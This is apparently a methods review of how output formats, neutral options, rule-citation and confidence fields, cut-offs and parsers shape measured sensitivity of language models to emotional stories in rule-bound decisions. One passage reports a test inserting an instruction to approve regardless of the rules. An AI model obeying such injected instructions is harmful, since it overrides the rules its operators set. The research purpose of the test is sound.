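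In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire of 62 political propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had pushed models to pick one of the four. They gave ten models the same options without that push and counted a reply as valid if it chose one. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid replies most often, on 76% and 71% of the propositions. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave none.

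The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only six refused to answer. An evaluator who drops such replies as invalid therefore mostly loses replies with some content, often a balanced position that the questionnaire has no option for.

Once told to choose, GPT-3.5 gave valid replies at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still gave hardly any. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

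Röttger and colleagues also compared multiple choice with open-ended writing, such as a blog post, where the prompt still demanded a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in multiple choice and mostly disagreed with the same 19 in open-ended writing. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement, as some would have if the changes came from random instability. Wording also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions when only the phrasing of the opening question changed.

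Both settings required the model to take a side, so these reversals come from the answer format, not from the lack of a neutral option. One possible cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, added open-text answers partly because of this tendency. A similar pull towards APPROVE would cancel out of decision drift if it were the same size in every condition.

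*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how leaving out a neutral option affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparisons on a four-point scale and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons on the five-point scale.

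The forced choice may have created a preference in that result, or the neutral option may have hidden a weak one. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that forced choices carry information. In the study, 24 models compared 16 values in the abstract and then chose between actions in concrete dilemmas, and each method produced a ranking of the values. When the models had only two options, the two rankings often agreed poorly.

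The researchers then allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. Models gave them 48.2% to 100% of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the remaining abstract preferences and its forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings), so the forced choices reflected something stable. But when they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models gave so few decisive answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

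A forced choice seems to show which way a model leans, and a neutral option seems to show whether that lean is strong enough to act on. An evaluator needs to know whether the real system will have a neutral option. If it can pass a case to a person, a decision field with only two values doesn't match how the system will be used.

Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-way dilemmas. Most models then chose the compromise more often than any other option, as did human participants. The literature review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction as disputed. One study it cites found stronger cultural effects without closed choices, and another found fairly consistent answers across the two formats.

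These are mostly questions of opinion. When a rule and a complete file settle the case, "it depends" is a wrong answer, so removing that option does little harm. The closed list of decisions matters more when the file is incomplete. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) includes a grade appeal supported only by a letter from the student's roommate. The rules require a denial, but an official might well ask for a doctor's note first, and the schema has no value for requesting more evidence.

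Refusals also occur in tasks that resemble institutional decisions. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for numerical ratings in cases such as hiring and inviting a tenant to a viewing. Some of the few invalid replies from instruction-tuned models were statements that the model could not make a hiring decision. Constrained decoding would have hidden these refusals, but the researchers requested the number only through the prompt.

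A closed list can change a sensitivity estimate as well as an approval rate. Suppose an emotional story makes a model ask for documents more often, and that it would otherwise have denied those applications:

| | Approve | Deny | Ask for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| With story | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Decision drift is zero here because the approval rate stays at 10%. If the evaluator drops the requests as invalid, approvals rise from 12.5% to 16.7% of the remaining replies, a drift of about 4 points. If a two-value schema turns half of the requests into approvals, the approval rates become 20% and 30%, a drift of 10 points. If it turns all of them into denials, the drift is zero again, so it doesn't show the change in the model's behaviour.

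### Three accounts of the rule-citation field

Evaluators often ask for the rules so that they can check the decision, but the request may also affect the decision. There are three main possibilities:

- **Attention.** Having to cite a rule makes the model give more weight to the rules and less to the story. The field then lowers the sensitivity that the study is trying to measure.
- **Justification.** The model settles on a decision and then finds a rule that fits it. The field has no effect on the decision, and the cited rule may not be the real reason.
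- **Record.** The model applies a rule and the field reports which one. The field has no effect on the decision, and the citation is accurate.

Removing the field tests the attention account, which predicts that sensitivity will rise. The other two accounts predict no change. To distinguish between those two, the evaluator has to change a rule, or a fact it depends on, and see whether the decision changes. More than one account could be true, since a model might apply a numerical threshold faithfully and still rationalise a judgement about whether a student made "substantial progress".

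The rule-citation field can also lower measured sensitivity after the model has answered. Chun and Elkins kept a reply only if it had valid JSON, a permitted decision and a rule citation. If a model swayed by a story approves an application without finding a rule to cite, this filter removes the reply. The remaining replies would understate the model's sensitivity, even if the request for a citation changed no decisions.

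### Why the order of the fields matters

Most language models generate text from left to right, so rules listed after the decision cannot affect it. The instruction to list them can still affect the decision because it is in the prompt from the start. A model that uses hidden reasoning before its visible reply may also work through the rules there, in which case they can affect the decision whichever field comes first.

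The left-to-right argument does not apply to diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) studies these models and uses two prompts that ask for reasoning and a numerical answer, one with the reasoning first and the other with the answer first. This pair of prompts would suit other evaluations too.

Most comparisons of reasoning and answers change more than the order of the two. Fan's answer-only schema, for example, left out the reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of model preferences, instructs models with thinking switched off to reply with only "A" or "B", but invites models with thinking switched on to reason first. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the setting or from the prompt.

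There is good evidence that writing reasons first can change a judgement. Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters that expressed different cultural values, either directly or after giving a rationale. The rationale significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Its largest effect, on the dimension of long-term versus short-term orientation, was 0.77, with ratings scaled from −1 to +1. Switching between rating letters in pairs and rating them separately had an effect of at most 0.17. The rationale had almost no effect (0.015) on another dimension, attitudes to unequal power.

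Evaluating a cover letter takes much more judgement than applying a credit-score threshold, so the effect on rule-bound decisions could be far smaller. Its direction is also hard to predict. A model that has to cite a rule first might choose a rule that excludes hardship stories, which would make it more likely to deny, or it might choose the wrong rule and follow it.

The reasons can inform the decision only if the model writes them first. Geng and colleagues' maths prompt for JSON replies puts a reasoning field before the answer field and tells the model to reason before answering. One of Fan's prompts goes further and has the model solve the problem in ordinary prose, then convert the solution to JSON in the same reply. Both arrangements can influence the results of a sensitivity study, because the written reasons help produce the decision. The safest choice is the order that the real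 system uses.

### Whether the cited rule is the operative one

A citation that fits the decision is weak evidence that the model used the rule to decide. Chun and Elkins report no inconsistent rule citations among the valid replies in their main experiment. We would expect this if the citations recorded the rules the model used, but a model that decided first and then looked for a suitable rule could also give consistent citations.

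A better test is to change the facts and check whether the decision changes correctly. In one loan case, the applicant's credit score is 672 and the rule requires 680, so the correct decision is DENY. Raising the score to 700 should change the decision to APPROVE. Models passed such checks 82.2% of the time overall. In four financial and medical cases they passed at least 97% of the time, which suggests that the thresholds determined those decisions. In two academic cases about documentation they passed only about half the time, so a cited documentation rule is a less trustworthy explanation than a cited credit-score rule.

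Removing a rule is another option. Each set of rules in the study includes one that declares personal stories inadmissible. A model might cite this rule when it denies an application, but removing these rules changed the drift by only 0.9 points on average, so the models apparently didn't need them to disregard the story. That doesn't prove that a citation of such a rule is false, since a denial can have more than one sufficient reason, such as a low credit score.

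The study's full schema also has a field for the model to list the inadmissible facts it ignored. When the prompt contained an emotional story, 53.9% of replies included emotional keywords in this field, compared with 4.8% for neutral text. The field evidently records some of what the model noticed, but it can't show that the model ignored those facts, because a model could list a story there after being influenced by it.

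Reasoning traces are somewhat more informative because they come before the decision. In every trace that Chun and Elkins examined from the emotional condition, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the story and rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. This fits both the attention account and the record account, since the prompt had already told the model to cite rules and ignore inadmissible material. The researchers treat the traces as evidence about process, but not as a full explanation of the mechanism.

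### Two tests of the output format

In their main experiment, Chun and Elkins found almost no drift (−0.1 points across eight models and nine cases), and they ran two further experiments to test whether the output format had caused that result. Eight models decided the same nine cases with either an emotional story or a neutral passage. The first experiment compared the full schema (decision, admissible facts used, inadmissible facts ignored and rules cited) with one that kept only the decision and the rules cited. The second compared JSON with free text. Drift is in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

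| Experiment | Output | Decision drift | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Four fields | −0.9 (−4.5 to +2.6) | 5.6% |
| Schema | Two fields | −0.1 (−3.5 to +3.3) | 2.1% |
| Free text | Free text | −0.8 (−4.2 to +2.8) | 0.0% |
| Free text | JSON | −0.5 (−4.0 to +2.9) | 6.0% |

The paper concludes that neither the field for ignored facts nor JSON itself explains the result. All four estimates are close to zero, which supports that conclusion. If JSON had been suppressing a strong response to the stories, the free-text drift should have been clearly positive, but it was slightly negative.

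The claim that format makes no difference depends on the gap between two drifts, however, and that gap is less certain than either drift. The intervals for the two schemas extend about 3.55 and 3.4 points either side of their centres. If the two sets of runs are independent, the margin on the difference is

$$\sqrt{3.55^2 + 3.4^2} \approx 4.9$$

The difference between the schemas is therefore 0.8 points, with an interval from about −4.1 to +5.7. The free-text comparison has nearly the same margin of error. The study's equivalence margin is 3 points either way, so by that standard these figures don't show that the effect of format is negligible.

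The published intervals may be wider than necessary, though. They are about as wide as they would be if all the runs were draws from a single pool with an approval rate of about a third. But the same nine cases appear in both conditions, and much of the variation is between cases that should be approved and cases that should be denied. In the study's test of two reasoning models, drift was exactly zero in every case for both models, yet the pooled interval ran from −9.3 to +6.5. Comparing runs within each case and model would probably give a much tighter estimate for these nine cases.

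A more precise estimate still wouldn't isolate the effect of the rule-citation field, because both schemas include it. The free-text version drops the JSON fields but also includes an instruction to explain the reasoning, which could offset the loss of a required citation. The printed prompt template also has a separate instruction to cite rules, and the description of the free-text version mentions only the removal of the JSON requirement. If the citation instruction stayed in, the models were told to cite rules in every version.

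The order of the fields further weakens the schema test. Chun and Elkins were concerned that listing the ignored facts before or during the decision might help models disregard the story. But the printed template puts the decision first. If the models followed that order, they wrote the list after the decision, so its contents could not have affected the decision. Removing the list then tested only the effect of asking for it.

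Free text did not give the models a completely free choice either. The program that read the replies extracted a decision from every one, in 19.5% of cases by taking the first match it found. It could therefore have recorded APPROVE or DENY for a reply that hedged or asked for documents. Röttger and colleagues avoided this in their open-ended test by letting the classifier answer "neither". Because the program always found a decision, the 0% invalid rate for free text does not show that the models always made one.

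The most serious limitation is probably the use of clear-cut cases, where a change of schema is unlikely to alter the answer. Chun and Elkins also tested three ambiguous cases, and the largest drift was 8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9), in an appeal that depended on whether a 40% complete assignment showed "substantial progress". They rightly treat this as a lead to follow up, since it was the largest of many comparisons. But they did not repeat the format comparisons on these cases, where a format effect would have been more likely to appear.

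A direct test of the rule-citation field would use borderline cases and compare three JSON schemas, which would ask for the decision alone, the decision followed by the citation, and the citation followed by the decision. The decision-only prompt would also have to omit the instruction to cite rules. The evaluator should keep every reply with a readable decision, whether or not it cites a rule, because otherwise the three versions would also differ in which replies were discarded.

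## What a confidence field measures

A confidence field holds the model's stated confidence in its decision, usually as a number between 0 and 1. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the reply, and the decoding software does not connect it to the probabilities the model gave to APPROVE and DENY. Evaluators measuring sensitivity can use the number as a finer measure than the decision, or they can discard replies whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Whether either use is sound depends on what the number measures.

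### Stated confidence and its neighbours

Suppose a model approves a loan application that the rules require it to deny, and writes a confidence of 0.95. At the point where the decision begins, it gave APPROVE a token probability of 0.70. When the evaluator runs the same prompt 20 times, 14 replies approve, so agreement across samples is 70%. Only the six denials are correct, so accuracy is 30%.

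Token probability and agreement match here because the model gives its decision straight away and the software samples from its probabilities unchanged. Changing the temperature or having the model reason first can make them differ. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. At 0.7, the value in the main experiment of Chun and Elkins, a 70% chance of approval becomes 77%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so nearly all 20 replies would approve. If the model reasons first, each run may give its decision a probability close to one because the decision follows from the reasoning already written, even though different runs reach different decisions.

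Some researchers also measure P(True) by showing the model a finished answer and estimating the probability it gives to that answer being true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collects several of these measures on the same trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave an answer and a confidence in one JSON reply, a second call estimated P(True), and three more calls answered the question from scratch to measure agreement. Three calls allow only four levels of agreement (none, a third, two thirds or all), so agreement is a coarse measure unless the evaluator makes many calls.

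### Calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Of all the replies with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.85 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
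| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by its share of the decisions. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5 points. The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 88.5% and an accuracy of 81%.

A well-calibrated confidence number can still be uninformative about a particular reply. A model that wrote 0.81 every time would have no calibration error on these decisions, but its confidence would not distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Both a confidence cut-off and any analysis that looks for small shifts need confidence to make that distinction.

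Measured calibration also depends on how answers are marked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports an accuracy of 86% for DeepSeek under automatic marking. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after a check corrected four answers wrongly marked as errors and removed a question about the origin of French fries, whose answer is disputed. A model with an average confidence of 90% would look overconfident under the first marking and slightly underconfident under the second. In a decision study, the evaluator can't check calibration on the ambiguous cases, where a confidence score would be most useful, because they have no agreed answer.

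### How the question changes the number

The choice of scale can determine whether a model gives a confidence rating at all. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), six models wrote code for predicting risk in child-welfare cases and then rated their confidence that the code dealt with a particular modelling problem. In 331 of 1,260 responses, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when offered categories. An evaluator using the percentage question would have had no confidence value for about a quarter of the responses.

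Labels can make a scale less open to interpretation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, each tied to a probability range, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar scale and converts each label to the midpoint of its range, so the highest possible value is 0.95. A numeric field allows 1.0, so a model that reports the highest available confidence can be recorded as 0.95 in one evaluation and 1.0 in another.

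The tone of the prompt also affects stated confidence, which is a problem for a study of emotional stories. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding cues about the user's attitude consistently raised stated confidence. Approval raised it most, but criticism and even irrelevant cues raised it as well. The link between stated confidence and the model's internal probabilities also weakened, so the extra confidence had no basis in those probabilities. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities did not significantly help.

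A model's stated confidence may also depend on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts that present an answer as the model's own with prompts in which the user supplies it. In a decision schema's confidence field, the model always rates its own decision, so the rating carries the overconfidence that the title describes.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* states its main finding in its title. Tracking commitment more than correctness would be a flaw in a measure of accuracy, but it may suit a sensitivity study, which is more concerned with how close the model came to a different decision.

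Protocols also differ in where they place the confidence field. The prompt in *BAS* (2026), a method for evaluating confidence, puts it on the line after the answer. The two studies with ten labels collect it in a separate call that includes the answer. Confidence given after the answer can depend on it, whereas confidence given first is a forecast about an answer the model has not yet written. Values from the two positions therefore shouldn't be compared, even if they use the same scale.

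An evaluator can measure how much the prompt's wording affects the reported confidence by keeping the answer fixed and asking for the confidence again in different words. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* does this with two equivalent prompts. Asking the whole question again could also change the answer, making it hard to tell whether the confidence changed because of the wording.

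### One estimate or several

Jhang (2026) reports in the literature review of *Hearsay or Fact?* that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that most of the confidence values models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, reduced the calibration error. Tian and colleagues (2023) had found that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers instead of one improved calibration on two sets of questions but worsened it on a third.

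Jhang examined how this crowding affects a study of changes in models' estimates. The models estimated the probability of a hypothesis before and after reading a new sentence that made it more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain seem less likely. If a model already puts the probability at 100%, a supporting sentence can't raise it, so the study will record no influence even if the sentence had some.

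Jhang compared a single direct estimate with a weighted distribution, in which the model lists five estimates with weights that add up to one and the researcher takes the weighted average. The weighted version reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 configurations of models and access methods, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But it often made the estimates less sensitive to new information. New information moved the probability in the expected direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points, depending on the configuration, and switching to the weighted version changed that movement by −13.7 to +0.5 points.

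The averaging probably explains part of the loss. Suppose a model lists 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 30%, with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The weighted average is 81.5%, and the plain average is 66%. If averaging pulls the estimates from before and after the new sentence towards the middle, they end up closer together. Gemma 31B's results fit this explanation. Compared with the direct estimate, movement fell by 6.98 points with a plain average and 2.85 with the weighted one, but rose by 0.64 when Jhang used only the estimate with the largest weight.

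These are probabilities of an outside event, so the results may not carry over exactly to a model's confidence in its own decision. The dataset also specifies only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so Jhang can't say whether the direct estimates moved too much or the weighted ones too little. The size of a shift in confidence depends partly on how the model is asked, so evaluators can't compare shifts between two studies that ask differently.

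### Confidence under gain and loss framing

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education and law. They varied only whether the prompt described the same odds as a gain ("a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive outcome") or as a loss ("a 40% chance that it will not"). Seven models replied in JSON, recommending "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rating their confidence in that recommendation from 1 to 5. The prompt did not explain what the points on the scale meant.

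The framing changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% switched between "yes" and "no". Confidence differed between the two versions by 0.70 points on average, ignoring direction, and was 0.35 points higher under the loss framing. That average conceals a reversal:

| Chance of a good outcome | Average size of difference | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | +0.79 |
| 40% | 0.71 | +0.56 |
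| 60% | 0.58 | +0.19 |
| 80% | 0.63 | −0.14 |

Part of the rise in confidence may come from the models rating a different recommendation. About 60% of all changes went from "uncertain" under the gain framing to "no" under the loss framing, and a model may well report higher confidence in a firm answer. If so, the field repeats information already in the recommendation. Finding out what the field adds would require comparing only the pairs in which the recommendation stayed the same.

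Zhang and colleagues also had three people rate how certain each reply sounded, in 140 pairs, without seeing the model's own scores. Their ratings correlated moderately with the confidence field (0.407). The raters found no significant difference in certainty between the two framings (0.08 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.24). They often disagreed, which would lower the correlation, but an evaluator still can't assume that a reply with a confidence score of 5 sounds certain.

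The published results for each model allow a rough check on whether sensitivity and changes in confidence are correlated. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases, but its confidence moved by a fairly typical 0.62 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence moved by 1.57 points, more than twice as much as any other model's, and it changed its recommendation in 33% of cases. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.07. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but I see no evidence in these results that a model's confidence scores can be used to measure its sensitivity.

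In a follow-up with three of the models, the researchers rewrote the gain and loss prompts to state both probabilities in one standard sentence, and the average difference in confidence fell from 0.48 to 0.15. The two prompts should then be identical, so 0.15 is roughly how much the confidence field varies between two runs of the same prompt.

### Whether asking for confidence changes the decision

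A confidence field could change a model's answers if being told to state a confidence makes the model more careful. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tests this directly by comparing results on eight tasks with and without the request for confidence, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy did not change, but the request modestly shifted the internal probabilities of base models, which have had no training in following instructions.

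This is reassuring but not sufficient for a sensitivity study. Unchanged accuracy can hide changed decisions, as in the format studies, and the test did not examine whether the request alters a model's response to a story. A small shift in internal probabilities could change the decision in a borderline case, though not in a clear one. Evaluators could check for this by running the story and control conditions both with and without the field.

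### Confidence as a continuous outcome

A decision has only two values, so a story that makes the model waver without changing its mind leaves no trace in decision drift. Stated confidence might reveal it. The evaluator first has to put approvals and denials on one scale, with an approval score $a$ calculated from the confidence $c$:

$$a = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the decision is APPROVE} \\ 1 - c & \text{if the decision is DENY} \end{cases}$$

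If the model denies an application with a confidence of 0.95 in the control condition and 0.80 with the story, the approval score rises from 0.05 to 0.20 even though the decision stays the same.

Averaging the raw confidence instead can miss a real effect. Suppose the story raises the confidence of one approval from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the confidence of one denial from 0.8 to 0.6. Both replies moved towards approval. The average confidence is 0.7 with and without the story, but the average approval score rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

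The approval score also has a weakness, because it assumes that a change in confidence reflects a change in the model's tendency to approve. The attitude cues described earlier raised confidence whether or not that tendency changed. Suppose 80% of decisions are denials and the story raises every confidence value from 0.85 to 0.90. The average approval score falls from 0.29 to 0.26, which looks like a 3-point move towards denial. The evaluator can detect this by analysing approvals and denials separately. If the story increases the tendency to approve, confidence should rise among approvals and fall among denials. If it only changes the tone, confidence should move in the same direction in both groups.

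The scale is also coarser than it looks. If most values are multiples of five between 80% and 100%, the field has about five levels, and a slight shift in the model's leaning may not change the number. Asking for a probability for each option would help somewhat. One prompt in *BAS* asks for several likely answers with confidences that must add up to one. If the only options were APPROVE and DENY, the confidence for APPROVE would be the approval score.

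### What a cut-off at 0.8 removes

If evaluators analyse only the replies with high reported confidence, they may exclude borderline cases, where a model should be least sure and a story is most likely to change the decision.

Suppose each condition has 1,000 runs, 800 on clear cases and 200 on borderline ones. The story has no effect on the clear cases but raises approvals in the borderline ones from 40% to 60%. Whatever it decides, the model gives a confidence of at least 0.8 in all the clear runs but in only 10% of the borderline runs.

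| | Runs per condition | Approvals in control | Approvals with story | Decision drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Borderline cases | 200 | 80 | 120 | +20 points |
| All replies | 1,000 | 280 | 320 | +4 points |
| Confidence of at least 0.8 | 820 | 208 | 212 | +0.5 points |

The cut-off reduces the drift from 4 points to 0.5. With an equivalence margin of 3 points, a study could go from finding an effect outside the margin to reporting a negligible one. Comparing attrition (the share of runs that yield no valid reply) between conditions would not reveal this, because the cut-off removes exactly 18% of replies from each.

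The cut-off can also produce an effect where none exists. In an example with the same clear cases, the model approves half of the borderline applications in both conditions, so the true drift is zero. In the control condition, its confidence in all of these borderline decisions is below 0.8. With the story, it writes 0.85 when it approves and 0.75 when it denies. The cut-off then keeps 200 approvals out of 800 decisions in the control condition and 300 out of 900 with the story, an apparent drift of 8.3 percentage points. This is selection bias, caused by filtering on confidence, which the story can change.

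The number 0.8 doesn't have a fixed meaning either. On the ten-label scale, a cut-off of 0.8 would drop "Very good chance" and keep "Highly likely". On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.8 and is kept if the evaluator divides by five, but it becomes 0.75 and is dropped if the evaluator rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1.

Sorting cases by confidence is safer than sorting replies. The evaluator can measure confidence on each case in separate runs without the story, group the cases by confidence, and report drift for every group with all replies included. Each case then belongs to the same group in both conditions, and borderline cases remain in the results.

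### The two versions of Chun and Elkins

The two versions of Chun and Elkins's paper differ on whether the models stated a confidence. The first version prints a schema with four fields: the decision, the cited rules, a confidence score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a brief explanation. The revision prints the four-field schema described earlier, which has no confidence score. Chun and Elkins do not list a confidence cut-off among their filtering rules.

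The first version states that models kept "similar confidence levels" whatever the story, but the accompanying figure is for response entropy, which differed by only 0.010 bits between conditions. Entropy measures how evenly the decisions divide between the options, so it reflects agreement, not stated confidence. It also doesn't show which option was favored. Approval rates of 40% and 60% have the same entropy, 0.97 bits, so even a 20-point drift could leave it unchanged.

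The revision compares reply length in the two conditions and finds almost no difference for any model (a standardised difference below 0.05). Reply length is at best a rough proxy for confidence, because a model can deny an application in the same number of words whether its confidence is high or low, particularly when the schema determines most of what it writes.

The revision also includes a set of runs at temperature 0 with the same dates as the first version's main experiment and the same count of valid replies, 12,113 out of 12,960. The two versions therefore give different schemas for what appear to be the same runs. Anyone replicating those runs, or looking for shifts in confidence in them, would need the original prompts and replies to see which fields the models filled in.

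## What counts as an invalid output, and what is done with it

Whether an output is invalid depends on the evaluator's checks, so a reply that denies a loan in plain words can be invalid in one evaluation and valid in another. Chun and Elkins attempted 17,280 runs in their main experiment and kept 16,564 (95.9%). How much the 716 excluded runs matter depends on why they failed and whether they contained a decision.

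### Sorting failures by cause

| Cause | Example | Can a decision still be read? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed JSON | A missing bracket, or a sentence before the opening brace | Usually |
| Missing field | A decision with no rules cited | Yes, unless the decision is what's missing |
| Value outside the list | "DENIED", or "REFER TO MANAGER" | Sometimes |
| Refusal | "I can't make lending decisions" | No, but the refusal is a behaviour worth counting |
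| Truncation | The reply stops at the token limit | Yes, if the decision came before the cut |
| API failure | A timeout or a server error | No, because there is no reply |

Malformed JSON is usually the least serious of these, since the model has made a decision and only made a syntax error in writing it. But the rate of such errors can depend on the prompt. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, the failure rate rose from 5.5% to 27.2%, which they attribute to models that obeyed the instruction but wrote malformed output. An evaluator who treated those failures as random noise would have missed part of the models' response to the instruction.

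Values outside the permitted list require some judgement. "DENIED" obviously means DENY, while "REFER TO MANAGER" is neither of the permitted decisions. Other values are ambiguous. The medical cases in the study use PRIORITIZE and WAIT instead of APPROVE and DENY, so DENY in a triage case probably means WAIT, but that is a guess. It is best to list the accepted variants before looking at the results.

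Evaluators can learn about a model from its refusals and its requests for more evidence. If a hardship story makes a model decline to decide, the story has affected the model's response, and an evaluator who groups that reply with malformed JSON will miss this effect.

A reply cut off at the token limit would usually still contain the decision if that field comes first, as it does in the prompt template in Chun and Elkins. They capped replies at 500 tokens, except for DeepSeek V3-0324, which had 2,048. The average reply was a little over 160 tokens, well below either limit, but that average seems to cover only valid replies, so it can't show how many others reached the cap. The replication instructions list a separate rerun for DeepSeek, perhaps because the first run hit the lower limit, though the paper doesn't explain the rerun.

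An API failure is not evidence about the model, and the evaluator can run the prompt again. The error message is worth checking, because some services may report a blocked prompt as an error, and a story about personal danger is more likely to trigger a content filter than a neutral passage is.

### Five replies to the mortgage case

The choice of parser (the program that extracts the decision from a reply) can matter as much as the choice of model. Take a mortgage application that a rule, F1, says to deny because the applicant's credit score is below 680. Suppose a model gives these five replies:

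1. A complete JSON object with the decision DENY and a citation of rule F1.
2. A complete JSON object with the decision APPROVE and no field for rules.
3. A JSON object with the decision DENY that reaches the token limit partway through a list of facts.
4. A sentence of prose: "I cannot approve this application because the credit score is below 680."
5. Another sentence of prose: "Please send an updated credit report before I approve or deny this application."

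A strict parser accepts only valid JSON that contains a permitted decision and a rule citation. A lenient parser searches for the words "approve" and "deny", ignoring case, and takes whichever comes first. A model-based parser passes the reply to a second language model, which returns APPROVE, DENY or "neither". We assume that the second model classifies all five replies correctly.

| Reply | Strict | Lenient | Model-based |
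|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete JSON, DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| 2. APPROVE without a citation | Invalid | APPROVE | APPROVE |
| 3. Truncated JSON, DENY | Invalid | DENY | DENY |
| 4. "I cannot approve" | Invalid | APPROVE | DENY |
| 5. Request for a credit report | Invalid | APPROVE | Neither |
| Approval rate | 0% (0 of 1) | 60% (3 of 5) | 25% (1 of 4) |

The strict parser discards three legible decisions. The lenient parser misreads two replies, yet it would look best in a table of attrition because it never reports a failure. It also tends to mistake denials for approvals, because a model that denies an application may well write "cannot approve", while one that approves an application rarely writes "cannot deny". The prompt in Chun and Elkins also lists APPROVE before DENY, so a reply that begins by repeating the options would count as an approval.

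Most parsers are less crude than this. In the free-text experiment by Chun and Elkins, the parser found an explicit label such as "Decision:" in 61.9% of replies and a decision in bold type in another 14.8%. It took the first match in 19.5% of replies, and the risk applies mainly to those.

The model-based parser has a different weakness. If the second model is given the credit score and the rule, it may decide the case itself and return the correct decision instead of the one in the reply. The evaluator should give it only the reply, not the case file, and allow "neither" as an answer. Labelling a sample of replies from both conditions by hand, without knowing which condition each came from, also helps check that the parser is equally accurate in both.

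An evaluator can apply the strict parser first, then a program that repairs brackets and strips surrounding text, and then a model for any outputs that still fail to parse. Recording which step produced each decision lets the evaluator recompute the drift under stricter or looser rules.

### The filter in Chun and Elkins

The strict parser above applies the three conditions that Chun and Elkins set for keeping a reply. The requirement for a rule citation removes an approval like the second reply, even though its decision is clear. This requirement may have removed very little in the main experiment, since Chun and Elkins attribute all 716 failures to malformed JSON or API errors. They don't say whether an empty list of rules would pass.

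The free-text experiment gives some evidence that the filter can reject outputs with readable decisions. In its JSON condition, 4.0% of the 2,880 runs yielded no decision, but the reported failure rate was 6.0%. The nearly 60 runs that make up the difference presumably had a readable decision but failed some other check. A missing citation is an obvious possibility.

The paper also reports "100% schema compliance among returned responses". This is true by definition, because it counts only the 16,564 responses that passed the filter as "returned". A reply with a missing bracket doesn't count, even though the model did return it. By this method, the base model Qwen3 8B would also be 100% compliant, since the 152 replies that passed would count and the 68.3% of its 480 runs that failed would not. For the main experiment, the share of all attempts that passed, 95.9%, is more informative.

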